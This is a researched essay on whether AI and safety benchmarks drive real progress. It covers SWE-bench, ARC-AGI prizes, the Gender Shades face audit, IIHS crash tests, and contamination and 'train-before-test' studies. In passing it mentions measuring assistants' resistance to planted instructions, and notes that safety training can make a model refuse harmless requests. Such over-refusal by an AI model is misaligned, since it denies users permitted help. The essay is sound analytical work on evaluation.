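SWE-bench, released in October 2023 by a group led from Princeton University, tests whether models can fix 2,294 reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects by changing the code so that each project's own tests pass. The best model at the time solved 1.96%. Start-ups and academics then built scaffolds that let a model search the code, edit it and run tests, and the large AI companies began to put their SWE-bench scores in product announcements.

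The published SWE-bench scores come from two task sets, however. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human programmers had checked. GPT-4o with the best open-source scaffold scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on Verified. The score doubled although the model had not improved, so a curve that joins the two sets exaggerates progress. On Verified alone, the best score rose from about 60% to nearly 100% within a year, according to Stanford's AI Index. Some of that rise may not reflect skill. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit that found faulty tests and signs that the models' training data had included the projects' code.

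Even if the test were flawless, it would be hard to attribute the improvement to SWE-bench. Programmers pay for AI assistants, so companies already had a commercial reason to make their models better at fixing code. Code also suits reinforcement learning because a program can check whether an answer works. SWE-bench probably helped by giving scaffold builders a common target, and it may have shifted effort towards fixing Python faults and away from other work, such as designing new software. Testing its influence would require scores on comparable coding tasks that developers weren't targeting.

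### ARC-AGI as an interrupted series

In an interrupted time series, researchers compare the trend before and after a dated change. The ARC-AGI puzzles come closest to providing one, because their history includes long periods of slow progress and a sudden increase in prize money. François Chollet, then a Google engineer, published them in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, to make it hard to prepare. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

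*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports scores on ARC's 100 private puzzles. The first contest, in 2020, offered $20,000, and the best entry solved 20%. Two more contests followed in 2022 and 2023, each offering $100,000, and the record reached 33% by the end of 2023. ARC Prize then ran from June to November 2024 and offered $1.1 million, including $600,000 for the first team to reach 85%. Nobody won the $600,000, but the record rose 22.5 points to 55.5% in those five months, after rising 13 points in the previous three years or more.

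General progress is an unusually poor explanation for this jump. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best ARC-AGI score stayed near 34%. Even the models of 2024 did poorly when given the puzzles directly, with GPT-4o solving 5% of a second, "semi-private" set. But the researcher Ryan Greenblatt got 43% on that set by having GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle and keeping those that worked on the examples. Another contestant reached 40% on the private set without a language model, by brute-force search through possible programs. The 2020 winner scored half that with the same general approach, so better language models can't explain the improvement.

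It is harder to show that the prize caused this work. MindsAI, the team that scored 55.5%, had also set the record of 33% the year before, and it had begun using its main technique, test-time training, in 2023. In test-time training, a model is briefly trained further on the examples in each puzzle before answering. MindsAI might have kept improving without a larger prize, and it gave up its claim to the money by not publishing its code. Greenblatt's method depended on a model that OpenAI had released only weeks before the contest opened.

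The size of the jump is uncertain too. Chollet and colleagues found that 49% of the private puzzles were each solved by at least one entry in the 2020 contest. They conclude that simple methods could already have reached 49% in 2020. That is too generous, because a real system would have had only two guesses per puzzle and would have had to know which entry to trust. Still, old methods could solve many of the puzzles, and part of the gain in 2024 may have come from combining approaches. Over the years, the organisers had also reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 puzzles, and each score leaked a little information about the answers.

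The evidence about effort is more direct. In 2024, 1,430 teams submitted 17,789 entries, and Chollet and colleagues knew of at least seven organisations with more than $1 million in funding that were working on the puzzles. Some had changed their plans to do this. The researchers organised the contest, so they have an interest in finding that it worked, but a start-up changing its plans is a concrete response. Even the slow years had contests, so the comparison is between small prizes and a large one with much more publicity. ARC-AGI's history is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a benchmark without a prize.

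In December 2024, about six weeks after the contest closed, ARC Prize announced that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% when it used far more computing power. Developers rarely say directly that they trained a model for a test, but OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this one on 75% of the public training puzzles. The training broke no rule, since those puzzles are there for that purpose. But ARC Prize had not tested the same model without that training, so outsiders couldn't tell how much it had helped.

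ARC-AGI-2 replaced the puzzles with harder ones in 2025, and this time the companies' models overtook the contest entries. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the winning team solved 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The number of teams had barely changed from the year before, but paper submissions rose from 47 to 90. Among commercial models, o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by the end of the year. Poetiq, a start-up, raised this to 54% with a program that made the model check and revise its answers, at 38 times the cost. By July 2026, ARC Prize had verified a score of 92.5%.

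Prize money can't explain much of this second rise, because the contest was only for teams that published their solutions, which excluded the commercial models. Publicity is a more likely influence, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores for new models in 2025. But in the same period companies trained their models to reason at length before answering, which also raised scores on mathematics and programming. In 2025 and 2026, ARC-AGI scores rose along with scores on other benchmarks, which they had not done from 2020 to 2023.

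Chollet and colleagues also suspect that the models had learned the format. Their prompt for Gemini 3 presented the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green, the colour ARC uses for it. They conclude that ARC puzzles were well represented in its training data, "accidentally or intentionally", but couldn't measure how much this raised the score. Keeping test puzzles private doesn't prevent practice on similar ones. Contestants practised this way openly, some with a collection of 400,000 artificial puzzles. ARC Prize responded by switching to interactive tasks in ARC-AGI-3.

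### Studies of many benchmarks at once

Famous benchmarks are a biased sample, because a benchmark usually becomes famous by attracting effort. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) looked at 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks, using results from Papers With Code, a public database of machine-learning results. Only about half had results from three or more dates, so publishing a test often attracts little effort. However, from a check of 20 datasets, they estimated that the database contained only about a third of record-setting results.

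For 654 benchmarks with enough data, they sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. (Some benchmarks have more than one curve because they use more than one measure.)

| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

ImageNet is one of their examples of steady growth, while CASP's hardest targets look more like the third group. Because the method compares shapes after rescaling, a curve can count as steady growth even if the total improvement was tiny. A flat curve may mean that systems reached the ceiling, that the problem was too hard, or that researchers lost interest.

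Ott and colleagues also compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 little-used ones. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones did. Two of the popular datasets had started as part of a competition, compared with three of the unpopular ones. Starting in a competition therefore doesn't guarantee lasting attention, although a sample of 40 is too small to rule out a moderate effect. The study also doesn't show that leaderboards make datasets popular, because researchers may be more willing to maintain one for a dataset they expect others to use.

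Akhtar and colleagues studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They compared the gap between the first and fifth models, $s_1 - s_5$, with the standard error of that gap, and turned the ratio into an index that is close to 1 when the leaders can't be told apart:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}.$$

Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had a saturation index of at least 0.7, which means that the gap between the leading models was no more than about 0.6 standard errors. But this count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they replaced the number of test items with its square root, so a test with 10,000 items counted as if it had 100. Such a test would count as saturated if its leaders scored near 90% and were 2.5 points apart. With all 10,000 items, the same gap would be about six standard errors, enough to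 clearly separate the models. When they used the full numbers, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although the ranking from most to least saturated changed little.

Age and test size had the most consistent links with saturation. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The link with size is partly built into the index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error. Benchmarks that had received more attention, as measured by citations, were more saturated, but this link was no longer statistically significant after Akhtar and colleagues controlled for age. The number of company reports that used a benchmark made no clear difference.

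The result is only weak evidence against the idea that attention drives scores up, which might lead the most popular tests to saturate first. Nearly all 60 benchmarks were already well known, and the index measures whether models' scores are close together, not how far they have improved. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually adapt to any fixed test, but say that their data don't identify the cause. Models have also had more years to improve since the older tests were released.

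Counts of papers show more clearly where researchers put their effort. Koch and colleagues used Papers With Code to follow 133 research tasks, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis, from 2015 to 2020. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers on a task use all its datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. After adjustment for the size and age of each task, the coefficient rose by 0.113, and the median across tasks reached 0.60 in 2020. The increase was smaller for language tasks. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

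Researchers also often chose a well-known dataset over one made for their problem. In half of the tasks, at least 58% of the papers that used a dataset took it from another task, even though most tasks had more datasets of their own than borrowed ones. This fits the idea that shared benchmarks coordinate research, since a result on a familiar test is easier to publish and compare. A new benchmark for a pressing problem therefore has to compete with established ones that may fit the problem less well.

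Koch and Peterson examined whether research methods narrowed too. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and searched about 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 for terms linked to five approaches to AI. The number of deep learning papers rose sharply from 2013, while the numbers for other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. They argue that benchmarks contributed because the safest way to publish was to start from the leading method and improve its score slightly.

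The field's history suggests that benchmarks alone weren't enough to narrow research to deep learning. From the late 1980s to 2011 the field also relied on benchmarks, yet several families of methods remained in use, partly because none was far ahead in accuracy. Research narrowed when deep learning could achieve higher scores with more data and computing power, and large companies had plenty of both. Researchers may also have moved to deep learning because it worked better, in which case the loss of variety was a reasonable tradeoff.

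Koch and Peterson describe one loss that resembles displacement. Machine-learning papers used to include learning curves, which plot a method's accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that needed little data could stand out. Tables that list only accuracy have largely replaced them, and a researcher now has less to gain from halving the amount of data a method needs.

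## Comparisons between what a safety or fairness test covered and what it left out

Score histories nearly always leave open the possibility that systems would have improved anyway. A comparison group can help to rule this out. Suppose the university group publishes North's attack success rate and also measures a third company, East, without telling anyone. A year later North has gone from 20% to 4%, and East from 21% to 15%. Both companies could draw on the same new research, so East's six points are a rough estimate of what North would have gained without the published test. The test gets credit for the other ten:

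$$(20 - 4) - (21 - 15) = 10.$$

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two companies would otherwise have improved at the same pace, and it needs a before and an after figure for each. The method can also compare two parts of one product when only one of them is tested. That removes differences between companies, though one part may still be harder to improve than the other.

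### An audit of face analysis

Several companies sell software that guesses whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that two existing sets of test photographs were poorly suited to checking this software, because 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. They built a more balanced set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

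In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii.

| Error rate, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only IBM's overall error rate of 12.1% would not have known that the product misclassified one in three darker-skinned women. Poor photographs could have caused this disparity, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore separately analyzed the 437 South African portraits, which were sharp and consistently lit. In that subset, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and no one in the other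 groups.

The researchers sent the three companies an anonymised version of the paper in December 2017 and published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its product in 66 days, Microsoft in 189 and Face++ in 190. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same portraits through the new versions in August 2018. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company, neither of which the first audit had covered.

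| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Change in points | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | −19.3 | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | −30.4 | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | −17.7 | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No test | 22.5% | Unknown | No test | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No test | 31.4% | Unknown | No test | 8.7% |

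The audit's test set has about 270 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's errors on them fell from roughly 56 to 4, Face++'s from 93 to 11, and IBM's from 94 to 46. These women make up about a fifth of the set, but they account for around half of IBM's total reduction in errors and more than 70% of Microsoft's and Face++'s. Some concentration was inevitable because error rates for lighter-skinned men were already below 1% and could hardly fall further. IBM and Microsoft also referred to the audit when they announced their updates, which is more direct evidence that it influenced their work.

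### How much the audit explains

Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved as fast as the three products in the first audit, from a worse start. But to match even IBM's gain of 17.7 points, the smallest of the three, Amazon would have had to misclassify about 49% of darker-skinned women in 2017, which is no better than random guessing. To match Face++'s gain, its error rate would have had to be 62%. Kairos would have needed a starting rate of at least 40% to match IBM's gain, while the worst product in the first audit had a rate of 34.7%. An industry-wide improvement large enough to explain the whole result is therefore unlikely, though a smaller one may explain part of it.

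Five companies is also a very small sample. The three named in the audit ended with the three lowest error rates for darker-skinned women. If naming made no difference, that would still happen by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose three companies from five. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't pick the other two companies at random. They chose Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit, and Amazon after news that it was promoting face recognition to police forces.

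Kairos had taken an interest in the audit and spoken publicly about the problem, but its product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Perhaps companies act quickly only when an audit names them, or perhaps Kairos had fewer engineers and less data. Amazon is a better comparison with IBM and Microsoft on resources because it is closer to them in size.

The effect of the test is hard to separate from the effect of the publicity. The audit reached the public through a *New York Times* article, a video and a website. It named three competing companies side by side, and any of them would have looked bad if its rivals had fixed the problem first. The same portraits might have changed nothing if they had been released as an obscure download. The case is therefore evidence about a test combined with public naming, and weaker evidence about a benchmark that developers are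 free to ignore.

The improvement could also be partly specific to these portraits. The researchers hadn't given the set to any company by the second audit, but the first paper explained how to rebuild it, and the portraits were on government websites. IBM made its own version. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that the companies may have fitted their products to the benchmark, and they had no second balanced set to test this on.

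In its own copy of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, and the outside audit found 16.97%. IBM counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the auditors counted every answer. Leaving out the uncertain answers removes many of the mistakes, so IBM's result made the problem look about a fifth as large.

### Differences between groups in face recognition

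Guessing someone's sex is a different task from face recognition, which decides if two photographs show the same person. In an updated version of their paper, Raji and Buolamwini point to a 2019 NIST study of 189 face-recognition algorithms. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. They were often most common for African American women, the group most similar to the one for which the audited companies had just improved at guessing sex.

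This doesn't prove that the gains failed to carry over, because NIST tested many more developers and there is no matching set of results from before the audit. But a company that had fixed its gender classifier couldn't assume that its face matching treated groups equally. Large gaps were also avoidable. NIST (2019) found that among algorithms that search for one face in a large collection, the most equitable were also among the most accurate.

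The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that ratios can make small risks look large. In its example, the false match rate for Black women is ten times the rate for white men, but still only 0.1%. The association represents companies that sell facial recognition systems, though its arithmetic is right. Whether 0.1% is small depends on the use, since a police search may compare one face with a very large collection.

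NIST now publishes these differences for each algorithm on its page *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables it last updated in March 2025. It sets every algorithm to make 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall, then reports the highest and lowest false match rates across groups that differ by age, sex and region of birth. According to NIST, these rates can differ even when the photographs are excellent, for example because the training data contained too few people from some group. Failures to match two photographs of the same person depend much more on lighting and camera angle, so better photography can narrow the differences between groups in these failures without any change to the algorithm.

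Publishing the gaps has given developers something to compete on. In 2022 the French company Idemia announced that its algorithm had the most even false match rates among the 100 most accurate, as Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reported. The announcement shows that at least one developer thought a fairness ranking was worth advertising, but it is the company's own claim and isn't evidence that NIST's table caused the improvement.

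More accurate face recognition algorithms don't determine how police use the matches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States involving mistaken face matches, as of March 2026. An arrest also requires an officer to act on the match. In one case, police held a woman who was eight months pregnant for a carjacking although the suspect in the surveillance video wasn't pregnant, a mistake that no accuracy test of the software would have caught.

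### Crash tests and the passenger's side

Car safety offers a cleaner comparison because the tested and untested parts belong to the same vehicle. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, has long run a "moderate overlap" test, in which 40% of a car's front hits a barrier. By 2012 nearly every model did well, but about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of well-rated cars involved only a front corner. These crashes can miss the main beams that absorb the impact.

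The institute therefore introduced a "small overlap" test, in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. Claims Journal (2012) reported the first results, for 11 midsize luxury cars. Two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor. Over the next four years, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

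The passenger's side had no such test. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. One would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst, the Toyota RAV4, the structure intruded as much as 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's, and the door opened. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, identify this kind of intrusion as the main reason for the lower ratings.

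Some difference between the sides is normal because supports for the steering wheel and pedals strengthen the driver's side, and crash results vary slightly between tests. IIHS thought ordinary variation could explain the small differences in two of the seven vehicles. But it can't explain a 13-inch difference, and the RAV4's history makes the cause fairly clear.

| Toyota RAV4 | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
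|---|---|---|
| Small overlap, 2013 model | Poor | No test |
| Small overlap, 2015 model | Good | Poor (provisional) |
| Moderate overlap, 2015 model | Good | Good (provisional) |
| Small overlap, 2019 model | Good | Good |

An IIHS spokesman told Torque News that Toyota had reinforced the driver's side after the 2013 redesign but not the passenger's side. The RAV4's passenger side did well in the moderate overlap crash, probably because countries that drive on the left test it on that side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and only on the left side of the car. Toyota could evidently build a strong right side, and did so for the crash that was tested there.

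The simpler reading of these results is that the driver's side improved and the passenger's side didn't. They aren't evidence of displacement, because there are no earlier small overlap results for passengers that could show a decline after 2012. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that meant quicker changes, which was reasonable, since every moving car has a driver and many have no front passenger. But the delay mattered, because more than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in the US in 2014.

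### What manufacturers did next

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its top award for 2018. The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) reported that 10 of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating. None had a poor or marginal structure. Among small SUVs, FenderBender (2018) reported in April that five of seven earned a good rating, up from one of seven two years earlier.

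Manufacturers had notice from the 2016 study, and some had evidently started improving their cars before the official ratings. An IIHS engineer quoted in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) said that many of the cars had better passenger airbags, apparently built for this test and for another that the government was considering, so the improvement can't be credited to IIHS alone. Progress was also uneven. In June 2018 FenderBender described a group of eight midsize SUVs in which six rated good or acceptable, but one airbag failed to deploy and a door came open.

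Manufacturers also took on part of the scoring process. If a model already had a good driver-side rating, IIHS (2017) allowed the manufacturer to submit video and data from its own passenger-side crash test. The institute assigned the rating and ran occasional audit tests. This resembles first-party reporting in AI, except that the procedure is fixed and an outsider examines the raw evidence.

By 2023 virtually every vehicle that IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides, according to *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). But the same gap between tested and untested protection had opened in IIHS's older moderate overlap test, which originally measured protection only in the front. When IIHS added a second dummy in the back seat, only two of 15 small SUVs earned a good rating.

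### Did the ratings save lives?

In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) compared driver deaths with the number of drivers in police-reported frontal crashes. They adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Compared with drivers of vehicles rated poor, the risk of death was 12% lower for drivers of vehicles rated good, 11% lower for those rated acceptable, and 5% lower for those rated marginal, though the 5% difference could have been due to chance.

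The 12% covers all frontal crashes because US records don't identify small overlap ones. If small overlap crashes accounted for a quarter of the deaths and the rating made no difference in other crashes, the risk of death in small overlap crashes would have to fall by nearly half to produce the 12%. The real effect could well be smaller. Vehicles with good ratings tend to be newer designs, and the analysis didn't adjust for the age of the design, so other safety improvements may account for some of the difference. IIHS was also evaluating its own test. Still, the deaths are evidence from outside the laboratory, which the study of gender classifiers lacks. There is no such evidence for the passenger's side either, because deaths are hard to compare when the seat may be empty.

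### Where the analogy with AI fails

Both cases show that developers can respond quickly to a narrow test, within months for software and a few years for cars. The crash tests also give much clearer evidence than the face audit that improvements can be limited to what a test measures. But cars differ from AI systems in ways that affect how far this lesson applies to AI.

To pass a crash test, a manufacturer has to change the car's steel or airbags, and even a change made purely for the rating will protect someone in a similar crash. An email assistant's attack success rate can fall merely because the model has learned the test's phrasing. Good scores on today's AI safety leaderboards therefore need more checking against new cases than a good crash rating does. People who attack AI systems also look for whatever the test left out, whereas a weakness on one side of a car doesn't make it more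 likely to hit a tree or utility pole on that side.

It is easier to see what a crash test omits than what a test of an AI assistant omits. A car has two sides and a known number of seats, so once engineers thought to ask about the passenger, they knew where to put the barrier. An AI assistant can receive almost any text, and nobody has a full list of the situations its tests should cover. AI developers also have nothing as complete as police crash records to check whether better scores led to less harm.

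The last difference could make gains spread further in AI than they did in cars. Strengthening the left side of a RAV4 does nothing for the right, because they are separate pieces of metal. A neural network uses many of the same parameters for different tasks, so training it against one attack may also help against others. That training may also make the model worse in other ways, for example by causing it to refuse harmless requests.

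## Experiments that test whether benchmark gains carry over

Suppose again that North's attack success rate falls from 20% to 4%. The new assistant may be better at resisting all kinds of planted instructions. It may have been trained on tasks laid out like the university group's, or it may have memorised test items from its training data. Or North may have tested ten versions and published the luckiest result. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but researchers can separate them because each would lead to a different result when the test changes.

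| Explanation of a higher score | Experiment that isolates it | Result if it is the whole explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Better general skill | Use new items and a different format | The gain remains |
| Practice with the format | Give every model the same practice | The lead disappears |
| Memorised items | Write new items of equal difficulty | The gain disappears on the new items |
| Selection of the luckiest run | Test the chosen version again | The score falls back to the average |

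### New items of the same kind

The best-known experiment with new items is now dated, since its models are from 2018 or earlier. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller photographs. Researchers had been tuning their models on the same test images for almost ten years, which gave good reason to suspect inflated scores. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the original sources, and followed the original labelling instructions.

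Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. To find out why, the researchers split the change in error rate into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

Here $L$ is the error rate, $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ are the populations of images they were drawn from. $L_S - L_D$ is the gap that arises because years of tuning on the old test images make the error rate look too low. $L_D - L_{D'}$ is the difference in difficulty between the two populations, and $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$ is random sampling error, about one percentage point with 10,000 images.

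Whether tuning or difficulty caused the drop can be tested by comparing a long series of models, but not from a single model. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the old images, so they should have lost the most if tuning were the cause, but they tended to lose slightly less. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% on the old images to 72.2% on the new ones, while that of AlexNet, the 2012 winner, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, so the lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. The models' ranking also barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were a little harder, and they could almost exactly restore the original ImageNet scores by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

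So the progress was real, even though the absolute scores depended on small choices in how people picked the images. The drop on ImageNet equaled about five years of progress in the field. Anyone who compared one model's score on the old set with another's on the new set would have learned almost nothing about the models.

Contamination is a greater risk for language models than it was for image classifiers. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for it in GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They had people write 1,205 new problems, named GSM1k, without help from any language model. Other people who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new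 problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes. A model that did clearly worse on GSM1k therefore probably had some advantage on GSM8K.

The largest drops were about 8 points. The Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's problems word for word tended to have larger drops. But the link was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorisation is probably only part of the explanation.

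The uneven drops affect comparisons more than the uniform ones on ImageNet did, because two models with equal GSM8K scores could be as much as 8 points apart on new problems. Zhang and colleagues also tested lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, and many did substantially worse on GSM1k. Even the models with large drops had learned some mathematics. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

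The leading models may have held up because their developers were more careful about keeping test items out of the training data, or because the models were good enough not to need memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The experiment is also limited in what it can detect, because the top models already scored over 95% on GSM8K, and a model that can solve nearly every problem has almost nothing to gain from having seen them.

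The GSM1k results are also dated, since the newest models tested are from mid-2024. Developers can look for contamination more directly by comparing their training data with the tests. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find shared wording, near copies and similar meaning. Outsiders can't run this check on most commercial models because the training data is private.

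### The same practice for every model

A test with new items in the same format as the old one doesn't show whether a model has practiced that format. Such practice breaks no rule and can start well before fine-tuning. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) scored pretraining documents by how closely they resembled benchmark examples and kept the top tenth of the text.

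Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, proposed to deal with unequal preparation by giving every model more of it. They took 56 base models, meaning models straight from pretraining, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because around that time developers began to describe putting question-and-answer material into pretraining. They then estimated the newer models' lead with the equation

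$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon.$$

$A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the point at which a model starts to do better than guessing, $r$ is the score from guessing, and $\epsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so $\theta$ is the lead of newer models over older ones with the same computation.

The lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers next fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The lead then fell to 0.5 points on each test, too small to distinguish from zero.

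The researchers also created such a lead on purpose. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the same material, and the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 points on GSM8K. Further training of both groups reduced these leads to 0.6 points.

Changing a test's format helps to separate practice from memorisation. MMLU lists four answers, and the model chooses one by letter. HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) usually don't list the options. The harness checks which answer has the highest probability, according to the model, as a continuation of the question.

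| Lead of newer models, in points | Most likely continuation | Lettered options | Lettered options after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

The questions were the same in every column. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have had some advantage in both formats, but they were ahead only when they had to choose a letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues infer that the newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions and didn't necessarily know more.

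The result for mathematics is harder to interpret, because the older models may have learned real mathematics from the six hundred thousand worked examples. In that case the newer models' lead on GSM8K was a real difference in skill, but other developers could easily close it. The comparison also holds computation constant, so newer models could still be better in absolute terms. Meta's openly available Llama 3 8B roughly matched the much larger Llama 2 70B after similar amounts of computation in pretraining, and it is far cheaper to run.

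A later paper by the same group, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), tested whether benchmarks agree more when every model has had the same preparation. It ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning each model on the benchmark's own training set. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average ordered about 76% of model pairs the same way before fine-tuning and 88% after.

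The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the researchers left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for example because many models didn't improve. The remaining benchmarks may therefore suit the method unusually well. Like those from Chen and colleagues' tune-before-test, the rankings describe how good each model could become after training, which is mainly useful to a company choosing a model to adapt.

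Another drawback of fine-tuning is that the result depends on the training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections, and its accuracy on the same test varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. They replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a single solved example, followed by reinforcement learning on the test questions without their answers. In the second stage, the model earns a reward when its answer matches the one it gives most often.

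Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, and to versions of it that other groups had trained to reason better. The published scores of those versions averaged 27 points above the base model's. After all the models received the same treatment, the gap almost disappeared. Differences in testing may explain some of the original gap, because the published scores came from several papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later scores themselves.

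One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the answers of a much stronger model, did stay ahead after all the models had received the same practice. Wang and Heckel also found the opposite problem on a test of medical diagnosis, where models did poorly at first because the task was unfamiliar but reached an accuracy comparable to doctors' after the same kind of practice. A low score on a new benchmark can therefore mean that developers have not yet prepared their models for it.

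### Publishing the best of many attempts

Selection can raise a score without any change to a model. Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants, and random noise in the test gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. If the noise follows a bell curve, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 15 points above the true value. The average bonus for $N$ variants is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_N)] = m_N s,$$

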